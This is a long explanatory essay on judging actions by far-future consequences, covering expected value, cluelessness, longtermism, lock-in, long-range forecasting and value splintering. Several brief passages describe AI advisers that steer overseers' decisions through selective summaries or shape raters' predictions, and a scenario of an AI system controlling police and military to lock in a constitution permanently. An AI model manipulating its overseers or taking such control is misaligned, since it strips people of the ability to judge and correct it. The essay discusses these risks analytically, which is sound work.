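# Judging actions by their long-term outcomes when the future is unlike the present

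## What it takes to judge an action by its long-term results

People commonly judge an action by its results. A city's decision to build a flood barrier is good if the barrier keeps the water out for a century at a bearable cost, and poor if it ruins the harbour. To judge the decision before building, the city has to forecast what will follow and decide whether it would be good. Both tasks get harder as the results move further into the future, and harder still when conditions would be unlike any that people have known, such as in a civilisation spread over several star systems. If an AI system does the judging on someone's behalf, a third task is to check the system's estimate of what that person would endorse.

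Moral philosophers have worked on the first two tasks mostly as part of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts everything an act brings about as a consequence, including the act itself. An *outcome* in this broad sense is the whole course of events that follows an action. The outcome of building a railway includes the towns that later grow beside it and the children of couples who met on the train.

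The value of such a course of events is not always the sum of its good and bad parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of a crime and its punishment. The punishment adds pain, yet someone can hold that a world with both is better than a world with the crime alone. For reasons like this, some consequentialists value each possible world as a single whole, and ask whether the world would be better with the action or without it.

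### The expected-value formula

Usually several outcomes are possible and nobody knows which will come about. Decision theorists therefore multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. The expected value of an action *a* is

EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o), with the sum running over all possible outcomes o.

The forecast, P(o | a), is the probability of outcome *o* if someone takes action *a*. The valuation, U(o), is the value, or utility, of that outcome. The best action is the one with the highest total of P(o | a) × U(o) across all possible outcomes.

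The formula does not specify which probabilities and values to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that P can stand for a person's degree of belief, an objective chance, or the confidence that the evidence warrants. Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill took utility to be pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now take it to measure what a person prefers, which makes it hard to compare one person's utility with another's.

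The formula requires scores that show how much better one outcome is than another, not just a ranking from best to worst. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and a walker scores staying dry with an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 and leaving it is worth 4. If the scores are instead 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so leaving it becomes the better choice. Adding the same amount to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes which action is best. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a negative score has no special meaning by itself.

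### An invented example: the settlement ships

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, an AI adviser recommends that a government launch settlement ships now, under a charter that nobody can change after departure. Launching has a 0.7 probability of leading to a vast digital society, whose members exist as software, and a 0.3 probability of leading to collapse. The government could also wait, which is worth 40 on everyone's scale.

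Two people can accept the same forecast and disagree about whether to launch because they value the outcomes differently. Someone who values total welfare scores the digital society at 100 and collapse at −10, so launching is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−10) = 67, well above waiting. Someone who values the continuity of human life as we know it scores the digital society at −50 and collapse at −10. Launching is then worth 0.7 × (−50) + 0.3 × (−10) = −38, which is worse than waiting.

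A change in the forecast can also reverse the judgment. If the probability of the digital society drops to 0.4, launching is worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × (−10) = 34 to the first person, which is less than the value of waiting.

| Main value | Probability of digital society | Value of launching | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 0.7 | 67 | 40 | Launch |
| Continuity of human life | 0.7 | −38 | 40 | Wait |
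| Total welfare | 0.4 | 34 | 40 | Wait |

For the first person, the tipping point is a probability of about 0.45, so a better forecast could be worth a great deal. For the second person, no forecast makes launching worth more than −10, so further study of the odds would be wasted effort. A third person agrees with the first that the digital society is better than waiting and that waiting is better than collapse, but scores the digital society at 60. Launching then scores 39, one point less than waiting, so that person should wait. To use the formula here, people must say *how much* better or worse a digital society would be than anything they have seen.

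The real debate about settling space has the same structure. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023) borrows two quantities from an essay by David Althaus: the ratio of good to bad that a person expects in the future, which is a forecast, and the rate at which that person would trade good against bad, which is a valuation. To find the second, Altha​us asks how many people would have to live in a utopia before one was willing to create a world in which 100 others suffer extremely. A person who demands a very large number, and who thinks that settling space would make extreme suffering more likely, should oppose settlement even if it protects humanity from extinction. If pressed, Gottlieb would favor settlement, but he is not very confident in the assumptions behind that answer.

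The distances between stars make the unchangeable charter more plausible. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler's estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can hold together only if a message can cross its territory within about three months. Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.2 light years away, so a message would take at least 4.2 years to get there. By Kohler's estimate, Earth could not govern a settlement there, whatever its founding documents said. Gottlieb also expects the risk that settlers' values drift away from Earth's to grow with distance.

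He also treats waiting as a serious option. Later settlers might be wiser and have cheaper propulsion, though delay does more harm if the present is unusually dangerous. *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term future, suggests that humanity might delay widespread settlement to keep its options open. So the 40 for waiting stands for both a forecast and a valuation of everything people might do with the extra time.

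### Conditions nobody has met

A machine-learning term describes the difficulty with both inputs. A situation is *off-distribution* if it lies outside the range of situations that formed and tested a person's judgement, a concept or a trained system. Benjamin Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered worktop, where one day there is a vase. Breaking the vase might be good, bad or neutral, and the robot's training is compatible with all three.

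Researchers saw the same thing in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the AI player learned to reach it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the player still jumped gaps and dodged enemies skillfully, but it ignored the coin and went to the right-hand wall, because it had learned to go right. More varied training helps, but Plaut doubts that it can ever cover everything, since the world keeps changing and a system may meet situations that weren't possible when it was trained.

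People are in much the same position with the settlement ships. They have no record of earlier launches from which to estimate the 0.7, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can weigh effects so remote, a worry known as cluelessness. The scores are no more certain. Concern for welfare and concern for the continuity of human life can agree on most ordinary choices and conflict only once a digital society is possible. Even a familiar standard may not apply in a space settlement, where life would restrict many everyday liberties. Gottlieb argues that many of our freedoms depend on circumstances on Earth, so counting those restrictions as a loss relies on a substantive and perhaps false assumption that Earth is the right standard.

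### Why early success cannot settle the matter

A government could try launching a few ships and watching how they fare instead of making a long-term forecast. This is sensible for actions that people can undo, but it works badly for *lock-in*, a state of affairs that is very hard to reverse, because the decisive evidence may arrive too late to use.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, the philosopher William MacAskill lists several possible causes of such lasting effects, including the widespread settlement of space and the creation of institutions enforced by advanced AI. In the full paper, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Roughly, this means that a good part of what is now undecided about how well the future goes would be settled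 by 2100. This is one person's judgement, and he says he is not confident that the events behind it will occur.

Early evidence can also be misleading. Strategy games allow a clean test of this because researchers can play a position to the end and see the result. In *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn*, Liu, Che and colleagues (2026) took pairs of positions from eight such games and counted how often the position with the higher current score led to the worse final result. This outcome, which they call a scoreboard trap, occurred in 8% to 68% of pairs, depending on the game.

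In Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game, the current score was misleading 26% of the time overall, so it was usually a fair guide. But in the first tenth of the game, when players lay their foundations, it was misleading 55% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. In the last tenth, the rate was 8%. The correlation between the current score and the final one was 0.81 in 60-turn games but only 0.12 in 80-turn games.

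When asked which of two Freeciv positions would end better, five leading AI models did well on ordinary pairs but chose correctly in only 26% to 34% of trap pairs, where the position with the higher score ends worse. The models were evidently relying on the score, and a warning in the prompt barely helped. Liu and colleagues then trained a small model on how positions had turned out, and it got 77.5% of the trap pairs right. Under a set of rules it had not trained on, the figure fell to 59%. Its training also depended on thousands of completed games, and there is no comparable set of completed histories for real civilisations.

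*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) used an AI judge to rate each step of an agent's work by how far it advanced the goal. In a task that involved heating a mug, the judge gave opening the microwave a score of 0.18 when it was shown only the immediate result, 0.66 when it was also shown the agent heating the mug, and 0.76 when it was shown the whole sequence.

Human ratings of AI advice have a related weakness. A person who rates advice on first hearing it is rating a prediction of how it will turn out, and the AI system may have influenced that prediction. *RLHS* (2025) proposes showing raters simulated consequences first, and its theoretical analysis finds that this generally brings the system closer to what users want. The analysis assumes a period long enough for the user to experience the results, but nobody who approves the settlement ships will live that long.

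### Why rules and virtues only partly avoid the question

Perhaps people should judge actions by rules or by character instead. Anyone can keep promises and refuse to kill the innocent without predicting the next thousand years, and sometimes this plainly seems the better way to decide. In a standard philosophical case called Transplant, a surgeon could save five patients by killing a sixth, who came in for routine tests, and using his organs. Killing him would result in fewer deaths overall, but most people find it abominable.

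The settlement ships are harder to handle this way. A government could launch them or wait without killing anyone or breaking a promise. A rule against binding people without their consent is more relevant, since the charter binds the settlers' descendants. But waiting may bind later generations too, if it leaves them all on one planet when a disaster comes. Deciding which is worse requires looking at where each choice leads. Appealing to virtues raises the same difficulty, because benevolence towards people not yet born requires some idea of what will happen to them. Gottlieb goes further, holding that every moral theory gives at least some weight to welfare, a point he attributes even to John Rawls, who rejected utilitarianism.

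Many consequentialists recommend living by rules. They distinguish what makes an act right from how a person should decide what to do. Similarly, an investor who cares only about total return may still do best to buy an index fund and stop calculating. But somebody must choose the rules, and on this view the good ones are those with good results. Our confidence in familiar rules comes from using them in familiar conditions. Some utilitarians reply to Transplant that moral intuitions evolved to fit normal situations and deserve little trust in such a strange case. Whether or not that reply defends the surgeon, the worry applies more strongly to a society of digital minds.

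The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions another option: counting only proximate consequences, and stopping wherever another person's voluntary act intervenes. On this view, if I give a friend steak knives and she later stabs her husband, the stabbing is not a consequence of my gift. This would make the settlement ships easy to judge, since most of what happens in the digital society will result from the settlers' own choices, but it would also exclude nearly everything that made the decision important.

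### The third task: what the overseer would endorse

An AI adviser can also err by misjudging the values of its *overseer*, the person or group whose judgement it should follow. Suppose the adviser's forecast of 0.7 is correct, but it believes the overseer cares about total welfare when the overseer actually cares about the continuity of human life. It will recommend launching, which it scores at 67, although the overseer's own values give −38. Beliefs about an overseer's values are hard to check because they often concern what the overseer would think after reflection that nobody has carried out. Paul Christiano argues in *Abstract approval-direction* that to evaluate a whole future of billions of years, people would probably have to learn more than humanity yet knows and become radically wiser. This is one reason he prefers approval-directed agents, whose overseers judge single actions.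 Asking the overseer does not always help either. Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, describes human preferences as underdefined, contradictory and manipulable, and warns that an AI system that summarises the options for a person can steer the decision without stating anything false.

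## Forecasting consequences centuries ahead

Helping someone across a road delays other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds are very likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, and everything that child and its descendants do is partly a result of the help. A forecast of the action's long-term outcome would have to include all of these effects, which nobody can predict.

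### Lenman's argument

The philosopher James Lenman turned this fact into an objection to consequentialism in a 2000 paper, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness". An action is *identity-affecting* if it changes which people will exist. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) set out the core of the argument in three steps:

1. Identity-affecting actions, and actions that lead to them, normally have massive consequences that nobody can trace.
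2. Many of the most serious actions plainly affect who will exist, and a very large number of apparently trivial actions lead to ones that do.
3. So many serious actions, and a great many trivial ones, have massive untraceable consequences. The foreseeable consequences are a drop in the ocean by comparison.

If we have no idea what our actions will lead to in the long run, we have no idea which of them consequentialism favours. An adequate moral theory has to guide people, so on this argument consequentialism is inadequate.

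A post on the Effective Altruism Forum with the same title as Lenman's paper, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, claims that each premise of this argument is probably false. One of its points is that distant consequences could matter enormously even if we are very bad at predicting them. That may rescue consequentialism as a theory, but it is little help to a person who has to choose. The philosopher Hilary Greaves notes in *Cluelessness* (2016) that other moral theories share the problem because they also give consequences some weight.

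### Whether unforeseeable effects fade or cancel out

Greaves rejects the view that remote effects are too small to worry about, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart illustrated by comparing them to the furthest ripples on a pond. She argues that even helping someone across a road can change which children are later born. The life of one child rather than another usually makes a bigger difference to the world than one person's safe crossing, and the number of lives affected grows with each generation.

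A better reply is that the good and bad surprises cancel out. Greaves tests this with the mathematics of random walks. Suppose an action has *n* independent, unforeseeable effects, each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value. Their total averages zero over many repetitions, but in any single history it will usually differ from zero, and the average distance from zero grows with the square root of *n*. That distance is about 8 units for 100 effects, 80 for 10,000, and 800 for a million.

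The gap keeps growing even as it shrinks from 8% to less than 0.1% of all the effects, which is why the effects can seem to cancel out. The foreseeable benefit of helping someone across the road is fixed, and it must be weighed against the size of the gap rather than its share. Greaves therefore accepts a good part of Lenman's case, agreeing that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one act will in fact turn out better than another.

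She disagrees with him about expected value, arguing that unforeseeable effects cancel out in what a person should expect, even though they don't in what actually happens. Helping at the roadside might, through some chain of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but not helping might do so too, through an equally plausible chain. If each has probability *p*, and the dictator would do harm *D*, the expected harm is *p* × *D* on both sides and drops out of the comparison. The foreseeable benefit then decides the matter.

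This step depends on a *principle of indifference*, which holds that possibilities should be given equal probabilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and you know only that each cover has a single colour. The principle gives red a probability of one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are red and nine other colours.

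Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. People rightly give heads a probability of one half when they know nothing about a coin, and medical statisticians often start from a prior that favours no result. She admits that nobody has worked out exactly when such reasoning is safe, but she thinks it is clearly safe in the roadside case. Her view of that case is hard to deny, since the two stories about the dictator differ only in which act causes the events.

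### Complex cluelessness

Greaves calls the roadside case *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is harmless. She worries about *complex* cluelessness, where there are real reasons to think that one action has the better long-run effects, real reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them.

Her example is a charity that gives out insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have good data on how many young children the nets save from malaria. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because those children may later have children of their own and because parents respond to lower child mortality by changing how many children they have. If overpopulation is a serious enough problem, the harm could outweigh the lives saved. If a larger population is good, the usual estimates of the nets' benefit are too low. Foreign money for clinics may also weaken the pressure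 on governments to provide health care themselves.

Indifference doesn't help here, because there's no mirror-image story in which withholding the nets has the same effects for the same reasons. The arguments are of different kinds, and the fact that they are inconclusive doesn't make the probability one half. The settlement ships present the same difficulty, since there are serious arguments both that spreading out protects a civilisation and that it multiplies the places where things can go terribly wrong.

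Greaves explores the idea that a clueless person should hold a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. To use invented numbers, one reasonable estimate might make giving money for bednets worth 5 more than keeping it, while another makes it worth 3 less. Three possible rules for choosing in this situation give the donor little help. On a liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some alternative beats it on *every* estimate, so giving and keeping are both permissible. On a restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative beats it on *any* estimate, so neither is permissible. A third rule leaves it indeterminate whether either is permissible.

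A more orthodox view is that rational people must settle on one set of probabilities, however they get there, and then act on it. Greaves allows that this may be right. It would remove the paralysis, though two people with the same evidence could then reach opposite verdicts about the nets. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues instead that her distinction between simple and complex cases does not hold, which would leave even the roadside case in doubt.

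### How long a predictable effect lasts

Even with complex cluelessness, people may sometimes have good reason to expect an action to improve the future. In those cases, they also need to know how long the improvement will last. An action's effects may go on forever, as the roadside case suggests, while the predictable part of those effects disappears.

Suppose an action creates a good institution. Each century there is a 10% chance that the action stops making a difference, perhaps because a war destroys the institution or because people would have created it by then anyway. The chance that the action still makes a difference after *n* centuries is 0.9 to the power *n*, which is 35% after 10 centuries and 0.5% after 50. The expected duration of the difference is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10 centuries.

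If there is also a 1% chance that the institution instead lasts 10,000 centuries, its expected duration becomes 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 110 centuries. Over nine tenths of that comes from the 1% chance.

| Chance of lasting 10,000 centuries | Expected duration in centuries | Share of the expected duration from that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.01% | 11 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 50% |
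| 1% | 110 | 91% |
| 5% | 510 | 98% |

If value builds up steadily, the institution is about five times as valuable at 1% as at 0.1%. Few people could credibly say which percentage is right.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney builds a fuller version of this calculation in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023). Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on effects on the far future, and Tarsney asks whether it still holds when those effects are hard to predict. He compares spending $1 million on public health in poor countries, which he assumes would produce 10,000 years of healthy life, with spending it on reducing the risk of human extinction, for instance through research on pandemics. He counts those 10,000 years as one unit of value, so the second option is better if its expected value is more than 1.

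The expected value of the second option is

Expected value (EV) is p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt, where time t runs from 1,000 years from now to the end of the period in which life is possible.

Here *p* is how much the money raises the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years, and v(t) is how much better it is at time *t* for a civilisation to exist than not. The term e^(−rt) is the chance that nothing has cancelled the difference by time *t*. A later catastrophe could cancel it by destroying the civilisation, or a new intelligent species could do so by replacing one that had died out. Such events occur at a rate of *r* per year.

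Tarsney deliberately picks low numbers. He assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so *p* is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If people never leave the solar system and life goes on at today's scale, v(t) is a constant 600,000 units a year. Multiplying *p* by 600,000 gives 0.000000012 units for each year that the difference lasts, so it must last about 80 million years on average to add up to 1 unit. This requires *r* to be below about 0.000000012 a year. Tarsney considers that extremely demanding, since the chance of another intelligent species evolving on Earth may alone exceed that rate.

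If people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, v(t) grows roughly with the cube of time, and the threshold rises to 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% a century. That is far easier to meet, but the 10% a century in the example above is still much too high. At roughly that rate, the pandemic research is worth about one three-thousandth as much as the health programme, by Tarsney's figures.

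Those results depend heavily on the other inputs. If the money reduced the risk more (*p* = 10⁻¹⁰) and the solar system came to hold a hundred times as much value as it does today, the threshold without space settlement would be 0.006 a year, which is half a million times easier to meet.

Tarsney thinks it is a mistake to settle on one value of *r*. If expansion across the stars has a one-in-a-thousand chance, and *r* has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a millionth or less given expansion, the combined chance is one in a million. That is enough to make the pandemic research worth at least 47 units. This result favours longtermism, but Tarsney is uneasy because it may depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits. He calls a willingness to let such probabilities decide what to do *fanaticism*, and he leaves open whether it is a mistake. One reviewer of his paper suggested giving some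 of the most favourable scenarios a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thought that overconfident, but could not show it to be wrong.

### Whether lock-in is possible

It matters a great deal whether anything could last for 10,000 centuries. Empires, religions and constitutions have all changed or vanished within a few thousand years, and it is natural to expect the same in the future. William MacAskill answers this objection in his 2025 essay for Forethought, *Persistent Path-Dependence*. He argues that past change need not continue, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot. Whether upheaval continues depends on whether its past causes do.

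MacAskill thinks several causes of political change may stop. Rulers die, and they can't fully control what their successors believe. An AI system could overcome both limits. Suppose a dominant world power wanted to preserve a constitution forever. It could train an AI system to understand and enforce that constitution, give it control of the police and the military, and store copies in many places. As newer systems took over the work, officials could reload the original and have it check that its successors had kept the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

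Very long lifespans would also help rulers stay in power, and so would the ability to design the next generation's preferences. People might even fix their own beliefs so that no evidence could change them. There would be fewer shocks from outside, too. A civilisation that had invented nearly everything would face few upheavals from new technology, and a single world power would have no rivals. If star systems were much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settled them first might keep them indefinitely.

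Nobody would need to plan all of this at the start. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40, and so on, which he calls *lock-in escape velocity*. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, it has about a 17% chance of getting through the 17 stages needed to last a million years. If it instead faces a constant 10% risk each century, its chance of lasting that long is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁰. The dispute over lock-in is largely about which of these patterns is closer to the truth. So far, nobody has seen a regime become steadily more secure over thousands of years.

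One good reason for doubt is that the plan for a permanent constitution starts with an AI system that reliably keeps the goal its makers gave it, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Another is distance. Like Gottlieb, a commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better …?* expects distant settlements to drift apart. That is a strong objection to the idea of a single culture ruling many stars, but a weaker one to the idea that the first division of the stars would last, because that would need only good defences.

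Tarsney thinks reforms to institutions or values probably have a higher *r* than efforts to prevent extinction, because later generations can undo a reform, or adopt it themselves if the first attempt fails. MacAskill argues that even extinction may be less final than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation at more than 50%. If none did, he gives about even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. On those guesses, preventing extinction mostly changes who lives here, and is worth perhaps a quarter of what people usually assume. Calling it an improvement assumes that the replacements would not be much better than us.

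That last judgment is an example of complex cluelessness, as are many judgments about lock-in. Someone might be sure that a constitution would last a million years and still have no idea whether those years would be better with it than without it. MacAskill separately requires that an effect last and that it change how good we should expect the future to be. His arguments are much stronger on the first condition than on the second.

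### How well people forecast over decades

There is little evidence on how accurate long-range forecasts are. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that most arguments about this are lists of anecdotes, in which optimists cite forecasts that came true and pessimists cite ones that didn't. A proper experiment would take at least ten years to produce results. Old forecasts are often too vague to score, or can only be checked against records that no longer exist.

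The psychologist Philip Tetlock provides a rare exception. In 1988 and 1997 he asked people to make forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports how accurate the forecasts were. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power, and the 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers counted forecasters as experts if they had worked professionally on the topic.

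The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event occurs and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The researchers also scored two simple rules: always predicting no change, and always predicting the rate at which changes occurred. The second rule has an unfair advantage, since nobody could have known that rate beforehand.

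| Topic and horizon | Always "no change" | Actual rate of change | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts became less accurate over longer periods but kept some accuracy. Over 25 years, the nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-experts. The experts also raised fewer false alarms. When they put the chance of a change above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Expertise made no difference in forecasts about borders, where errors grew about two and a half times as fast as they did for nuclear weapons.

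So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which certain sceptics had called impossible, but the finding is narrow. Tetlock and colleagues chose topics that change slowly to give the forecasters a chance, and they admit that this biased the test in the forecasters' favour. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. The nuclear result depends on just three countries that openly acquired nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and North Korea.

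In 1997, nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear war within 10 years at 5%, while other forecasters put it at 13%. For 25 years, the figures were 11% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. But the two groups' 100-year forecasts were almost the same, at 40% and 42%.

Their good record is also fragile. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, both groups would have scored terribly on that question, the experts (0.85) worse than the others (0.73). History runs only once, so nobody can tell whether the experts judged the risk well or the world was lucky.

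### What accuracy over years can show about centuries

We can still learn from forecasts of the next few years who understands a subject, who is overconfident, and who knows how risks add up. A 1% risk each year comes to 63% over a century, and the forecasters in the 1997 study tended to raise their estimates too slowly as the period got longer. Short-range forecasts can also help us anticipate the early steps towards lock-in, such as the arrival of a new technology or a government removing the limits on its own power. Tetlock and colleagues add that ignoring good track records altogether would require certainty that some sudden break had made the past worthless as a guide.

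Short-run outcomes provide almost no evidence about the probabilities that matter most. In the earlier example, an institution has a 10% chance of disappearing each century and a small chance of lasting for 10,000 centuries. If one forecaster puts that small chance at 1% and another at 0.1%, their estimates of the institution's expected duration differ by a factor of five. Yet the first gives it a 90.1% chance of surviving the next century, and the second gives it 90.01%. To find out which forecaster was right, researchers would have to watch hundreds of thousands of similar institutions for a hundred years.

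Watching a single institution helps even less. Suppose the first forecaster is right to start with a 1% chance that the institution is the long-lasting kind. If it survives a century, that chance rises to 1.1%. After ten centuries it is 2.8%, and it takes fifty to reach 66%. Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts looking more than a century ahead that could show how well people make them.

Better AI forecasters would not remove this limit. MacAskill expects advanced AI to model complex systems more precisely and forecast further ahead, and that may well happen. But people can check an AI system's forecasts, like human ones, only once the outcomes are known. Testing the system on the questions from 1997 doesn't avoid the wait, because it has probably learned from text that describes what happened next. Researchers could train a system only on older text, but that would still test its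 forecasts only over decades, in a world much like the one it had learned about.

Simulations are another way to get quick answers. Tetlock and colleagues suggest them because researchers can run history many times in a simulated battlefield or market and learn the true probability of an event. Simulations carry the same danger seen in Freeciv, where the trained model did much worse under new rules, because the rules of human life are also likely to change over thousands of years.

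## When the concepts in our values no longer fit the world

Suppose the government with the settlement ships had a perfect forecast that launching them would lead to a society of five million people in biological bodies and a billion minds running on computers, many of them copies of one another. Its constitution requires it to protect human beings. The government still could not tell whether launching would do that, because nobody has decided which of these inhabitants count as human beings. The remaining problem is how to value the outcome.

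Stuart Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman use four terms for this kind of breakdown and its repair:

- *Model splintering* happens when features and concepts that work in one picture of the world break down in another.
- *Value splintering* happens when a value, goal or preference stops working because the concepts behind it have splintered.
- *Concept extrapolation* means extending a concept from the old picture of the world to the new one.
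- *Value extrapolation* means doing this for a concept that is itself a value, goal or preference.

Armstrong argues that concepts break down because most of our words stand for bundles of features that usually occur together. "Honour" once covered reputation, chastity, integrity, revenge and a right to go first. People in an honour culture would have felt that these were one thing. If Homer had programmed an ancient AI system to increase people's honour, we would struggle today to say what it should be doing.

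Armstrong expects the same problem with the concept of happiness. Happy people today tend to have friends, reasonable health, a sense of identity and memories that connect one day to the next. He thinks there is no answer yet to whether a mind without continuous experience would be happy, and that people will have to choose an answer. Some choices would still be plainly wrong, such as counting statues of happy people as happy.

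### "Protect human beings", step by step

Today, people get the same total whether they count human beings by ancestry or genome, or count persons or minds, apart from disputed cases such as embryos. In an imagined future, three changes make these counts differ.

Gene editing could make it unclear who counts as human. A child with one edited gene is obviously human. But after many generations of editing for life in low gravity, some descendants might have genomes far outside today's human range, even though their ancestry traces back entirely to humans. They would be human if we defined the term by ancestry, but not if we defined it by genome.

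Then people learn to upload their minds to computers. An uploaded woman remembers her childhood and loves her children, but has no body or genome. Finally, the uploads make copies of themselves, so the number of minds no longer equals the number of persons.

Say the settlement has one million people with ordinary genomes, four million heavily edited descendants, and ten million uploaded people who each run as 100 copies. A power failure forces a choice between saving the habitat where the biological people live and saving the extra copies. One copy of each uploaded person will survive either way.

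| What counts as a human being | Number in the settlement | Lost with the habitat | Lost with the extra copies | What to save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A body with a genome in today's range | 1 million | 1 million | 0 | Habitat |
| A living body with human ancestors | 5 million | 5 million | 0 | Habitat |
| A distinct person, biological or uploaded | 15 million | 5 million | 0 | Habitat |
| Every running human mind | 1,005 million | 5 million | 990 million | Copies |

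Three of the rules give the same answer in the emergency even though their totals differ by a factor of 15, so a concept that has split into several meanings can still settle some choices. But if the copies have lived apart for fifty years and have different friends and memories, they look like distinct persons, and the third rule supports the opposite choice. The word "protect" also becomes hard to apply. If an engineer deletes a copy and restarts it from last week's backup, it is unclear whether anyone has died.

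Armstrong has a formal version of this. Let R be a value defined on situations as the old picture describes them. Let q be the map that takes a situation described in the new picture and redescribes it in old terms, by leaving out the new distinctions. An acceptable new value R* has to match the old one wherever the old one applied:

R*(e) = R(q(e)), for every situation e that the old picture covered.

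Many versions of R* pass this test. The value has survived if the natural ones also agree about new situations, and has splintered if they disagree. All four rules in the table match today's count, as does any weighted average of them whose weights add up to 1, so no amount of data about today's population can show which is right.

Much depends on what "natural" means here. A rule that values human lives until the year 2100 and human deaths afterwards also fits everything up to now. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on a podcast about AI safety research, Armstrong proposes ignoring such unexplained reversals unless people's behaviour gives evidence of them. He grants that deciding which changes are relevant takes human judgement. Relying on that judgement seems fine for calendar dates, but people would disagree about whether it matters that a mind runs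 on a computer.

### Missing facts, several heirs, or none

Some hard questions about the settlement come from missing information rather than splintering. If the habitat stops transmitting, the government may not know whether its five million inhabitants are alive, but the concept "alive" still applies to them, and the government could send a probe to find out. Similarly, an adviser may not know whether its overseer counts uploads as human. If the overseer has a firm view but has never mentioned it, the adviser can find out by asking.

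Asking the overseer does not work when they have no view to report. Armstrong calls values *underdefined* when they don't determine an answer in some situations, usually because a concept has several reasonable extensions. Temperature is his example from physics. The old idea of hot and cold developed into both a precise quantity that relates energy to entropy and the feeling of heat that neuroscientists study, and neither is a mistake. He similarly thinks the value of the *Mona Lisa* in human lives is undefined for anyone who has not worked it out.

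It can be hard to tell an underdefined value from a missing fact. Some people think science may one day discover whether uploads are conscious. Others think the concept "conscious" has to be extended to cover uploads, and that there are several reasonable ways to extend it. The first group would fund research before launching the ships, while the second would expect research to leave the question open.

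Sometimes the new picture of the world seems to contain nothing that corresponds to the old concept. Armstrong's example is the air and fire of ancient Greek physics. Nothing in modern theory really corresponds to them, although the prediction that a stone will sink in a pond still holds. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that he still talks about air and fire. Both are right, since people kept the everyday words after the theory was abandoned. What happens to a value depends on whether it relied on the everyday words or on the theory. A duty to bury the dead in their native soil has no obvious application to a mind that wasn't born anywhere.

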